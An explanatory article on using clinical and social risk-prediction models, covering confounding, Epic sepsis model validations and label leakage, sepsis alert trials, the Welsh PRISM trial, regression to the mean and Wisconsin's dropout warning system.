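The remedy is to predict the outcome under each treatment the doctor could choose, which researchers call prediction under intervention. For the cancer patients, such a model would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 70% either way for slow-growing ones. The difference between survival with and without radiotherapy is the treatment effect. A patient can also weigh these figures against their own priorities, and might accept a lower chance of survival to avoid side effects.

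Adding past treatment to an ordinary model as one more characteristic is not enough, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that often affect the outcome as well. Suppose that 2,000 pneumonia patients have identical records, but half look ill to an experienced doctor and half look well. Those who look ill have a 20% risk of dying if they stay at home and a 10% risk if they are in hospital. For those who look well, the risks are 2% and 1%. Hospital care therefore halves the risk in both groups. Doctors admit 900 of the patients who look ill and 100 of those who look well.

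| | Looked ill | Looked well | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted to hospital | 900 | 100 | 90 + 1 = 91 | 9.1% |
| Sent home | 100 | 900 | 20 + 18 = 38 | 3.8% |

In these records, hospital patients die more than twice as often as those sent home, so a model fitted to the records would make home look safer. But if the hospital had admitted all 2,000 patients, 5.5% would have died, compared with 11% if it had sent them all home. The error arises because a patient's appearance is a confounder, meaning that it influences both where the doctor sends them and whether they die.

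If the doctors had written down who looked ill, the researchers could have corrected for it. They would calculate the death rate under each treatment separately for patients who looked ill and patients who looked well, and then average the two rates according to how common each kind of patient is:

P(death if treated with t) = Σ P(death | t, appearance) × P(appearance).

For hospital care this gives 10% × ½ + 1% × ½, or 5.5%, which is the right answer. The calculation works only if the records contain every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, a condition known as unconfoundedness. In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Older patients are less likely to have surgery and also die sooner, so researchers must adjust for age. A genetic marker that affects survival does not confound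 the comparison if doctors did not know about it when they chose the treatment, because it affects only the outcome.

No amount of data can prove that the records include every confounder. Researchers can draw a diagram of what they believe causes what, so that others can criticize their assumptions. They can also calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result. Some methods do not require every confounder to be recorded, but they rely on other assumptions that may also be false. Algorithms that learn whole treatment rules from hospital records, such as a sepsis system discussed later, also depend on unconfoundedness.

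Randomised trials of treatments avoid the problem because they assign treatment at random. They are also useful for checking the predictions, since researchers can compare the predicted outcomes under each treatment with the actual outcomes of patients assigned to it. But most trials are too small to show how a treatment's effect varies across many patient characteristics. Trials that randomly give some clinicians access to a model do not check these predictions directly, because clinicians still choose each patient's treatment.

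The records must also contain similar patients who received each treatment, which is a difficulty in all three medical cases. The pneumonia researchers had data only on inpatients, so they had none on asthma patients who stayed at home. Cooper and colleagues planned to use a separate dataset covering both inpatients and outpatients to predict outcomes by where each patient was treated. The medical centre had given radiotherapy to everyone, so its records could show the 40% survival with treatment but not the 20% survival without it.

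Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that developers may build an ordinary outcome prediction model if they can test whether using it helps patients in a cheap and ethical cluster trial. If a trial would be too expensive, impractical or unethical, developers should prefer prediction under intervention, because its effect on patients is easier to foresee. A trial would be hard to justify for withdrawal of life support, and the records there are least informative about the patients with the worst predictions, because so few of them stay on life support long enough to see whether they recover.

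## Hospital alerts for sepsis

In sepsis, an infection leads to life-threatening failure of organs such as the lungs and kidneys. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to the international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026). A prediction of risk might seem enough to act on, because treatment, mainly antibiotics and intravenous fluids, works better the sooner it starts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) cites studies in which each hour of delay before treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

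Sepsis is hard to notice in time. Fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes, and ward staff may check on a patient only every few hours. Alerts are meant to help staff notice it sooner. Software reads the vital signs, test results and other entries in the electronic record, recalculates a score every few minutes, and notifies a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. The alert is advisory, and it can help only if it reaches someone who does not yet suspect sepsis and who then acts soon enough to change the outcome.

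### The first Epic model

Epic Systems sells the medical records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

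In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, testing it on patients from outside the organisations whose data Epic had used to build it. Dutta and colleagues report that the model had an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, its sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed two out of three patients with sepsis, and its positive predictive value was 12%, meaning about seven in eight alerts were false.

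Results elsewhere varied, with AUCs of up to 0.83. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they define sepsis, but the figure also depends on when the researchers stop counting scores. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and evaluated the same model with three different cut-offs:

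| Scores counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores that also came before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, an alert was right about as often as a random choice of patient would have been.

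### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient at 2:00 and suspects sepsis. At 2:05 the doctor orders antibiotics, a blood culture to look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues are short of oxygen. These orders go straight into the electronic record. The first Epic model used antibiotics as a predictor and recalculated its score every 20 minutes, so at 2:20 the score jumps and an alert appears. At 3:00 the laboratory results come back and the patient formally meets the criteria for sepsis.

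A standard validation would count the 2:20 alert as a correct prediction, made 40 minutes before onset. But the doctor learned nothing new from it, because the antibiotics had already been ordered.

The times in this example are typical. Among the Michigan patients with sepsis, the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a culture or a lactate test before that point. When Kamran and colleagues removed only the scores that came after a blood culture order, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Removing only the scores after a fluid order hardly changed the AUC.

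Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs already contain information about the outcome. The clinicians' own orders made the model look accurate, much as past treatment made asthma patients look safe in the pneumonia records.

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance, but it does not mean that low scores were a warning sign. Each patient's result was the highest score before the cut-off, and an earlier cut-off leaves fewer scores and fewer test results. Some of the fall may therefore come from a lack of data rather than from leakage. This is little defence of the model, because an early warning has to work with whatever data exist early on.

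### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first version.

In February 2026 Wong and colleagues published a validation of the model covering 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four American health systems, all of which had retrained it on local data. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

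| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit or stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flagged scores per correct one, four-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Median warning before clinicians' first order, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

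The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

The leak has mostly been fixed, since excluding scores that came after the clinicians' first order now lowers the AUC by at most 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found something similar at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, where the model ran on 198,494 visits and stays without anyone seeing its scores. Its AUC was 0.89 and did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order.

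It fell to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. The drop may mean that some of the old problem remains. But a combined measure of precision and sensitivity rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this analysis covered a smaller, sicker group of patients, who are harder to rank.

A high AUC can also come from including many patients who are easy to rule out. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them were unlikely to have sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75.

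The validations also leave out some patients. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at each site. Their definition of sepsis also requires a culture and antibiotics. If nobody recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, that patient counts as not having had it, and a correct alert counts as false. The study therefore cannot measure how many of these patients the model detects, although they are the ones an alert could help most.

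The same definition could make the model's predictions partly self-fulfilling. Clinicians at the four sites saw the alerts, and an alert might have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a sepsis case. This effect was probably small, because the share of patients with recorded sepsis did not rise after the new model went live, and the AUC was similar at Mass General Brigham, where nobody saw the scores.

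### The alerts in one hospital

The Michigan data cover a single large hospital over about 120 days. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83%, the counts come out roughly like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 807 | 5,320 | 6,127 |
| Not flagged | 538 | 25,977 | 26,515 |
| Total | 1,345 | 31,297 | 32,642 |

Each day the model would flag about 51 patients, of whom 7 would develop sepsis and 44 would not. It would miss another four or five patients who develop sepsis. If a nurse or doctor needed ten minutes to check each flagged patient, the checks would take more than eight hours of staff time a day.

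MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that mainly serves poorer patients, saw almost the same number of people as Michigan, about 270 a day. The model would flag only about 14 of them a day, 3 of whom would have sepsis. Michigan's patients are sicker and stay longer, so their scores have more chances to cross the threshold. A hospital therefore cannot estimate its own workload from an average of other hospitals.

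These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays above the threshold for a day has 96 flagged scores. The table of the four sites therefore has a separate row for scores, where a flag counts as correct only if the patient meets the criteria for sepsis within four hours. By that standard, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 flagged scores for each correct one.

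Hospitals can silence repeat alerts. If an alert blocks further ones for eight hours, the patient with 96 flagged scores sets off 3 alerts. But silencing can also block useful alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local retraining, on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay. It was 0.62 when they checked the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. With eight-hour silencing, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who developed sepsis had often set off a false alert earlier, which blocked the later, useful one.

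Tuttle and colleagues think the usual method overstates how well such models perform. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alert because they stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The team's hour-by-hour figure is lower than those from the other sites, perhaps because the Tufts hospitals had not retrained the model.

### Effects on patients

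None of these validations measured whether patients did better because of the alerts. The few randomised trials of such systems mostly show faster or more complete treatment, but are too small to establish whether the alerts reduce deaths.

ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomized trial of the first version of Epic's model at MetroHealth. Emergency department staff saw a warning flag for a random half of patients, and the system also notified a pharmacist. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that, among the 598 patients who had sepsis, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1. A model that had failed validation elsewhere therefore seems to have helped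 patients here. It was more accurate in that type of emergency department, with an AUC of 0.77 in one study, and notifying the pharmacist gave the hospital a second way to speed up antibiotics. The analysis covered only patients with sepsis, so it does not measure how false alarms affected everyone else.

The same review describes a cluster trial in a Thai hospital, where the model had an AUC of 0.93. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. These doctors were already quick, so even a very accurate alert could speed up treatment only a little.

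*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a randomized trial of 1,377 patients whose sepsis care was at risk of falling behind schedule. Doctors received a pager message for half of them. Of the patients whose doctors were messaged, 22.7% received all the recommended early care, compared with 17.1% of the others. Mortality was 8.4% with the messages and 8.3% without. Fewer than 60 patients died in each group, so the trial could not have detected a modest reduction in mortality.

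Larger claims come from studies without random assignment. The best known example concerns the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. In a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. These patients were about 18% less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

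Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it cannot show what would have happened without one. Confounding is also likely, because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly. A patient with obvious pneumonia may get a quick confirmation and respond well to antibiotics, while one with several illnesses and vague symptoms may get a late confirmation and die of something antibiotics do not treat. A well-staffed ward may respond faster and also give better care in general. Adams and colleagues could adjust only for recorded differences. In May, Bayesian Health (2026), which markets TREWS, announced that the FDA had cleared the system for sale. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites the 18% figure in its report on the clearance.

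Before-and-after studies have a different weakness, because other things change at the same time as the software. According to HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes*, deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points in two California emergency departments after they introduced the COMPOSER model.

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study of Epic's model, reports that 1.21% of inpatients died in the first four months after clinicians in one health system could see the scores. A statistical model fitted to earlier patients had predicted 1.82%. Long stays and antibiotic use were also less common than predicted.

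That is a fall of one third in deaths from all causes. Sepsis contributes to about one third of hospital deaths in the United States, so to cause that fall, the alert would have had to prevent nearly all deaths involving sepsis. The study includes about 195 hospital stays a day before the model went live and only about 111 a day afterwards, which suggests that a different mix of patients may help explain the fall. The later period also ended on 26 December, so it missed most of the winter. The alert may have helped, but we cannot tell from these figures by how much.

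### The SCREEN trial

The strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives comes from a much simpler tool, a bedside rule called qSOFA that uses no machine learning. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi et al., 2024) tested it in five Saudi hospitals. An alert appears if a patient has at least two of three signs within twelve hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

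SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, a kind of cluster trial in which every ward eventually gets the intervention, at a randomly assigned time. The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes 45 wards in nine groups, which switched on their alerts one group at a time. Until a ward's turn came, the software recorded its alerts without showing them to staff.

The analysis covered 60,055 patients. The raw death rates were 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, according to Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises trials. But after adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts (95% confidence interval, 7% to 23%). That would mean the alerts prevented one death for about every 206 patients admitted.

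An adjustment can turn equal death rates into a benefit because of the timing. Most patients without alerts came early in the trial, and most patients with alerts came later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Suppose the death rate without alerts was 2.8% in the first half and 3.9% in the second. Suppose also that three quarters of the patients without alerts came in the first half, and three quarters of those with alerts in the second. If the alerts cut deaths by 15% in both halves, the raw rates would be:

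without alerts: ¾ × 2.8% + ¼ × 3.9% ≈ 3.1%

with alerts: 0.85 × (¼ × 2.8% + ¾ × 3.9%) ≈ 3.1%

The benefit in this example is real, but it appears only in comparisons of patients from the same period. Patients in the real trial did differ in this way, with COVID-19 present at admission in 11.8% of those with alerts and 5.2% of those without.

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* questions the trial's result because the raw death rates were equal. It also argues that the trial should have counted all deaths within 90 days, since a patient who went home on day 10 and died on day 12 was counted as a survivor. The objection about uncounted deaths is a good one. The objection about raw rates is weaker, because they are the wrong comparison in a trial of this design, though it is uncomfortable that the whole result depends on a statistical model of a pandemic.

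The size of the effect is also hard to explain. One death prevented per 206 patients comes to about 140 among the 29,442 patients in the group where staff could see the alerts. Of the 4,299 in that group who set off an alert, 14.4% received fluids within twelve hours, compared with 6.8% of similar patients whose alerts stayed hidden, a difference of roughly 330 people. A similar number of extra patients received new antibiotics. It would be remarkable if treating a few hundred more people had prevented 140 deaths, so either staff also gave many patients the same treatment sooner, or the true effect is smaller than 15%.

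### Why a crude rule might help

qSOFA is not an especially good detector. The 2026 guidelines recommend other simple scores over it because it is less sensitive, as NEJM Clinician notes. Nobody has compared it with Epic's second version in a trial, so SCREEN does not show that the crude rule is better. The Epic model has simply not had a large randomised trial that measured deaths.

The crude rule in SCREEN may have helped because the alert was part of a larger change in how the wards worked. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospitals trained staff in how to respond and expected them to acknowledge and document each alert. Nurses acknowledged 73% of the visible alerts. The trial tested the rule together with this routine, so the routine may account for much of the effect.

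The signs reported in an alert may matter too. A nurse who learns that a patient is confused and breathing fast has a reason to go to the bedside, whatever the cause. A score of 37 out of 100 gives the nurse less information to act on. If the patient has a bleed or a failing heart instead of sepsis, a validation of sepsis prediction would count the alert as false, but the alert can still save the patient. SCREEN counted deaths from every cause, so its results would reflect such cases.

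The benefit an alert can provide also depends on how often staff would otherwise notice sepsis too late. At Michigan, clinicians had usually begun to act before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, partly because American hospitals must report how promptly they treat it.

The number of lives the alerts save depends on how doctors respond, but the AUC would be 0.82 whatever they do. About 7% of Michigan's patients with sepsis died in hospital, which would be 58 of the 807 whom the second version would flag in four months. In a rough calculation that takes the 4% per hour at face value, about 2 of those 58 would survive if every alert led to treatment one hour sooner. About 14 would survive if doctors gained the full seven hours of the median warning, and nobody would benefit if doctors ignored the alerts.

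### The cost of false alarms

The 44 false alarms a day take staff time from other patients, though ten minutes at the bedside for each would be a small sacrifice for sometimes saving a life. Staff who find that seven alerts in eight are false also have good reason to respond more slowly to the next one. Tuttle and colleagues doubt that clinicians could keep up with 24 false alerts for each true one.

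Raising the alert threshold helps less than one might expect. At Mass General Brigham, the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%, even at scores that very few patients reached. Decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, which are appropriate when acting on a false alert does little harm.

Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and kidney damage, promote resistant bacteria, and increase the risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that can be fatal. In SCREEN, the odds of a new *C. difficile* infection were 30% higher with visible alerts, and the odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher. But fewer patients acquired multidrug-resistant bacteria, and fewer needed drugs to support their blood pressure. None of these differences is certain, because SCREEN measured many outcomes and relied heavily on statistical adjustment, but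 overtreatment is a plausible cause of the increases in *C. difficile* infection and kidney treatment.

Under the 2026 guidelines, as summarised in *The evolution of sepsis care*, doctors should give antibiotics within one hour if sepsis is highly probable and within three hours if it is possible, and they should be more cautious if it is unlikely. An alert with a positive predictive value of 13% does not by itself make sepsis highly probable. Someone has to examine the patient, and that examination mostly determines which group the patient belongs in. If the Michigan hospital let the software order antibiotics for everyone it flagged, it would start them each day in about 44 people who did not have sepsis to reach 7 who did, some of whom were already getting them.

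## Risk scores used to target help: Welsh general practices and Wisconsin schools

Sepsis alerts concern the next few hours, but health services and schools also use risk scores that look a year or more ahead to choose who should get extra help before anything goes wrong. Staff have weeks to respond, and the help is usually harmless, such as a home visit, a medicines review or a meeting with a school counsellor. Hospital admissions in Wales did not fall after general practices received such a score, and researchers in Wisconsin could not establish that one had raised graduation rates, even though an accurate score should do well under these conditions.

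### PRISM and the hope behind it

About half of emergency hospital admissions in England come from 5% of the population, mostly older people with several illnesses, and researchers estimate that one admission in five is avoidable. If general practitioners (GPs) knew in advance who was likely to be admitted, they could step in earlier. NHS Wales developed a model called PRISM to identify these patients, using the records of 300,000 people. It estimates a patient's risk of an emergency admission in the next year from 37 variables, including past use of health care and the deprivation of the area. Each month the software updates these risk scores and sorts a practice's patients into four groups, from the lowest-scoring 80% to the highest-scoring 0.5%.

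Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, measured PRISM's accuracy on 51,600 patients. Its AUC was 0.749, about the same as that of similar tools. Its calibration was poorer, because it underestimated high risks and overestimated the lowest ones. But it clearly separated patients who often needed hospital care from those who did not. Before practices had the software, patients in the highest-risk group averaged 3.5 emergency admissions a year, and those in the lowest-risk group averaged 0.06.

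### The PRISMATIC trial

Snooks and colleagues tested PRISM in a stepped-wedge trial, the design that SCREEN later used for sepsis alerts. Of the 77 general practices in one health board in south Wales, 32 volunteered. All started without the software, and the researchers then switched it on for 11 groups in random order. Practices also received two hours of training and a handbook, and could ask two local GPs for advice. Each practice decided for itself what to do for high-risk patients.

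The trial followed 230,099 patients between February 2013 and September 2014. According to the paper, once practices had PRISM, emergency admissions rose by 1%, visits to emergency departments by 3%, outpatient visits by 5% and time in hospital by 3%. Health care cost £76 more per patient per year (95% confidence interval, £46 to £106), although the software and training cost about 11p per patient in the first year.

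Patients do not seem to have gained from the extra care. Deaths were 9.25 per 1,000 patients a year with PRISM and 9.58 without, a difference that could easily be chance, according to the longer trial report, *Predictive risk stratification model* (2018). Satisfaction fell slightly. Physical health scores from a postal survey rose, but they are hard to trust. Higher scores should mean better health, yet the patients at highest risk scored much better than those at lowest risk.

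### Testing the result

The reported increases depend on how the researchers measured admissions. A few patients go into hospital very often, and to stop them from dominating the results, the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus each patient's yearly rate. The "1%" is therefore a change in one plus the rate, not in the rate itself. They also published the ordinary averages, which do not always agree:

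| Risk group | Emergency admissions per patient per year, without PRISM | With PRISM | Adjusted change | Adjusted change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 80% | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.002 | +0.006 |
| Next 15% | 0.29 | 0.37 | +0.053 | +0.026 |
| Next 4.5% | 1.07 | 1.05 | −0.035 | +0.061 |
| Highest 0.5% | 3.48 | 3.30 | −0.063 | +0.110 |
| All patients | 0.16 | 0.17 | +0.005 | +0.011 |

In the two highest-risk groups, the ones PRISM was meant to help, average admissions fell slightly while the logarithm rose. For example, suppose one patient has no admissions in a year and another has nine, and with PRISM they have two and six. The average falls from 4.5 to 4, but the average logarithm rises from 1.15 to 1.52, because the logarithm gives more weight to the first patient's two new admissions than to the three the second patient avoided.

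Time in hospital shows the same conflict for the whole population. It rose by 3% on the logarithmic measure, but the average number of days per patient fell from 0.79 to 0.73. The average matters more to the NHS because hospitals have to staff and pay for actual days.

Part of the rise in the logarithm may also come from how long the researchers observed each patient. If every patient had exactly one admission a year, then over six months half of them would have a yearly rate of two and the other half a rate of zero, so the average logarithm would be 0.55. Over a full year, the same patients would all have a rate of one, and the average logarithm would be 0.69. According to a summary by NIHR, the public body that funded the trial, 7.1% of patients had at least one emergency admission with PRISM and 4.7% without it. Since the yearly rates were almost equal, patients probably spent longer in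 the phase with PRISM, which would inflate the logarithmic results in this way.

The £76 estimate also has problems. Unadjusted average costs were £1,548 per patient with PRISM and £1,535 without, so most of the difference comes from statistical adjustment. About three fifths of the extra cost came from the lowest-risk 80% of patients, based on multiplying each risk group's adjusted increase by its size. PRISM gave GPs little reason to treat those patients differently. A change in health care use across the whole area, which the adjustment for time trends did not fully capture, would explain this pattern more easily. The confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow for a trial that randomised only the order of 11 groups of practices.

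Staff logged in to the software only 260 times in total, or about eight times per practice. PRISM could still have had an effect, because a single login was enough to print a list, and most practices printed one. They did so mainly because of the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a scheme that pays general practices for meeting targets. It paid them to identify the 0.5% of their patients at highest risk, about 35 people in an average practice, and to review their care. Practices in the trial received these payments throughout, but they did not have to identify or review anyone until they had PRISM. The trial therefore tested the software and the duty to review patients together, a limitation that Snooks and colleagues acknowledge.

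They suggest that the combination made GPs aware of unmet needs and more willing to send people to hospital. One GP told the trial's interviewers about calling patients in to plan their care and then admitting some because they looked unwell. This could explain why more of the high-risk patients went into hospital at least once, but not why costs were higher among low-risk patients. The extra admissions would not necessarily be a failure, because a patient who looks unwell may need to be in hospital.

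Admissions did not fall overall on either measure, which is good reason to doubt that giving PRISM to practices in this way prevents many admissions. The trial does not establish that the scores caused harm, or show what would happen if GPs had more to offer the patients on the list. The health service had planned to give practices more access to community teams of nurses and other professionals, but this did not happen.

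### The English follow-up

Wales halted its planned rollout because of the trial. Kingston, Snooks and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, put the saving at £220 million a year. That figure appears to be the trial's cost of £76 per patient multiplied by the population of Wales, so it is as uncertain as the cost per patient.

England had already committed £480 million, between 2014 and 2017, to a scheme in which practices listed high-risk patients and managed their care, mostly with the help of risk scores. The planned national evaluation never took place. More than two thirds of practices in England, Scotland and Northern Ireland now have access to a risk-scoring tool, according to Snooks, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*.

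PRISMATIC 2 is meant to find out what effect these tools had in England. It compares trends in admissions across about 200 areas that introduced them at different times, and examines whether GPs began to admit patients who were less ill. The study was due to end in July 2025, but in June 2026 PRIME Centre Wales, a research centre, still listed its outputs as "to follow".

### High risk and reducible risk

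Even a perfect list of high-risk patients is useful only if someone can lower their risk. A patient with severe lung disease, heart failure and no one at home may be almost certain to need hospital care this year whatever the GP does. Such a patient ranks near the top of the list but has little to gain from it, like patient A, whose 40% risk of death barely changed with treatment. Several GPs in the trial said they already knew their highest-risk patients and that these patients were already getting all the care available. Some thought they could do more for people at medium risk.

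The highest-risk patients are also too few to account for most emergency admissions. At the rates in the table, the top 0.5% of patients have about 11% of all emergency admissions, so if reviews prevented one in five of these, the total would fall by only about 2%. The lowest-risk 80% have about 30%, but a practice would have to review thousands of people to prevent a few admissions.

Better services might make the list more useful. Snooks, Watkins and colleagues describe a programme of integrated care in which the risk of admission fell among patients chosen for extra help but not among other patients. But they found no study that measured the effect of the score separately. In the randomised trials they reviewed, researchers had used a risk tool to choose patients for both the treatment and control groups, so the trials tested the extra care rather than the method of selecting patients.

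### Regression to the mean

Programmes for high-risk patients often look successful because of regression to the mean. People selected at an unusually bad time tend to do better afterwards, even if nobody helps them.

Suppose a town has 1,000 people with chronic illnesses. Of these, 100 are very unstable and each have a 50% chance of two or more hospital stays in any six months. The other 900 each have a 10% chance. In the first six months, 50 of the unstable people and 90 of the others have two or more stays, and a programme enrols all 140. If the programme has no effect, 25 of the first group and 9 of the second will have two or more stays in the next six months. The number of enrolled people with two or more stays will still have fallen from 140 to 34, or by 76%. Across the town, 140 people will again have two or more stays, but 106 of them will be people who had fewer than two in the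 first six months.

A well-calibrated model would have predicted the 34. The mistake is to judge the programme by comparing patients with their own past instead of with what would have happened to them without it. *Digital health tools and point solutions*, a 2026 article on measuring such programmes, warns that companies sometimes calculate their savings this way, for example by enrolling people who have just had a heart attack and comparing their costs with the year before.

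The best-known example is a programme run by the Camden Coalition, a health organisation in Camden, New Jersey. The Coalition used daily hospital data to find people who were repeatedly admitted, an approach called hotspotting. Staff worked intensively with them for one to three months after they left hospital, coordinating their care. Finkelstein and colleagues tested the programme in a randomised trial published in 2020. The review *Effectiveness of Social Needs Screening and Interventions in Clinical Settings* reports that 399 patients received the programme and 401 did not. All had been in hospital at least twice in the previous six months and had two or more chronic conditions.

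The programme had no significant effect on whether patients returned to hospital within 180 days. Admissions fell sharply among patients in the programme, but they fell by about as much in the control group. Comparing only the months before and after enrolment would have made the programme look successful.

The programme might have worked better if staff had been able to deliver more of it. Although 95% of patients engaged with it, fewer than 30% received both a home visit and a doctor's appointment as planned after leaving hospital. Many had no stable home or telephone, and doctors had few free appointments. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* (Yang, Wiest and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed data from 782 participants and found fewer readmissions among those who took part more fully. Several of the researchers work for the Coalition, but a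 more serious problem is that fuller participation was not randomly assigned. People with a home and a phone were easier to visit and may have been more likely to stay out of hospital anyway.

Researchers can also plan for regression to the mean. In a Dutch trial described in the protocol *Hotspotters Project*, patients wait two to eight months for help so that researchers can see how far their use of care falls without it.

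### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to find pupils who may not finish school. The system uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labels the risk of not graduating on time as low, moderate or high. High school counsellors use the labels to decide which new pupils to look at first. Each year about 11% of pupils receive the high-risk label.

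In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils who had received risk scores in eighth grade. The scores had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

The scores were badly calibrated and understated pupils' chances of graduating. This distorted the ranking because the error was larger for white pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, white pupils had a score of about 35% and other pupils about 60%. A counsellor who worked down the list would therefore reach white pupils before equally vulnerable pupils of other races, although one aim of the system was to narrow the gap between them.

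To estimate whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils whose scores fell just below the cut-off for high risk with those just above it. The two groups are almost identical, but only pupils below the cut-off get priority, so any sudden difference in graduation rates there is probably due to the label. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 5 percentage points compared with the moderate label. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the true effect could be large or zero.

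A gain of 5 points would be impressive for a label, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff, so it does not show whether schools helped those with much lower scores. It also does not show whether the whole system did any good, because pupils on both sides of the cutoff had scores.

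Randomised trials of other school warning systems have been disappointing. In one trial of 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

A randomised trial at Georgia State University had a better outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that graduation rates rose by 7 percentage points over six years when advisers used data to guide their work with students. Because the programme combined data with advising, we cannot tell from the trial how much the predictions contributed. The trial does show that such a programme can work when students receive help.

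### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about the pupils and another only on facts about their schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. They then compared the 11% of pupils each model rated least likely to graduate. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the first model's group and 68% in the group identified from school and district facts alone.

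School-level information did nearly as well because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts, and over 90% of the pupils in those five qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

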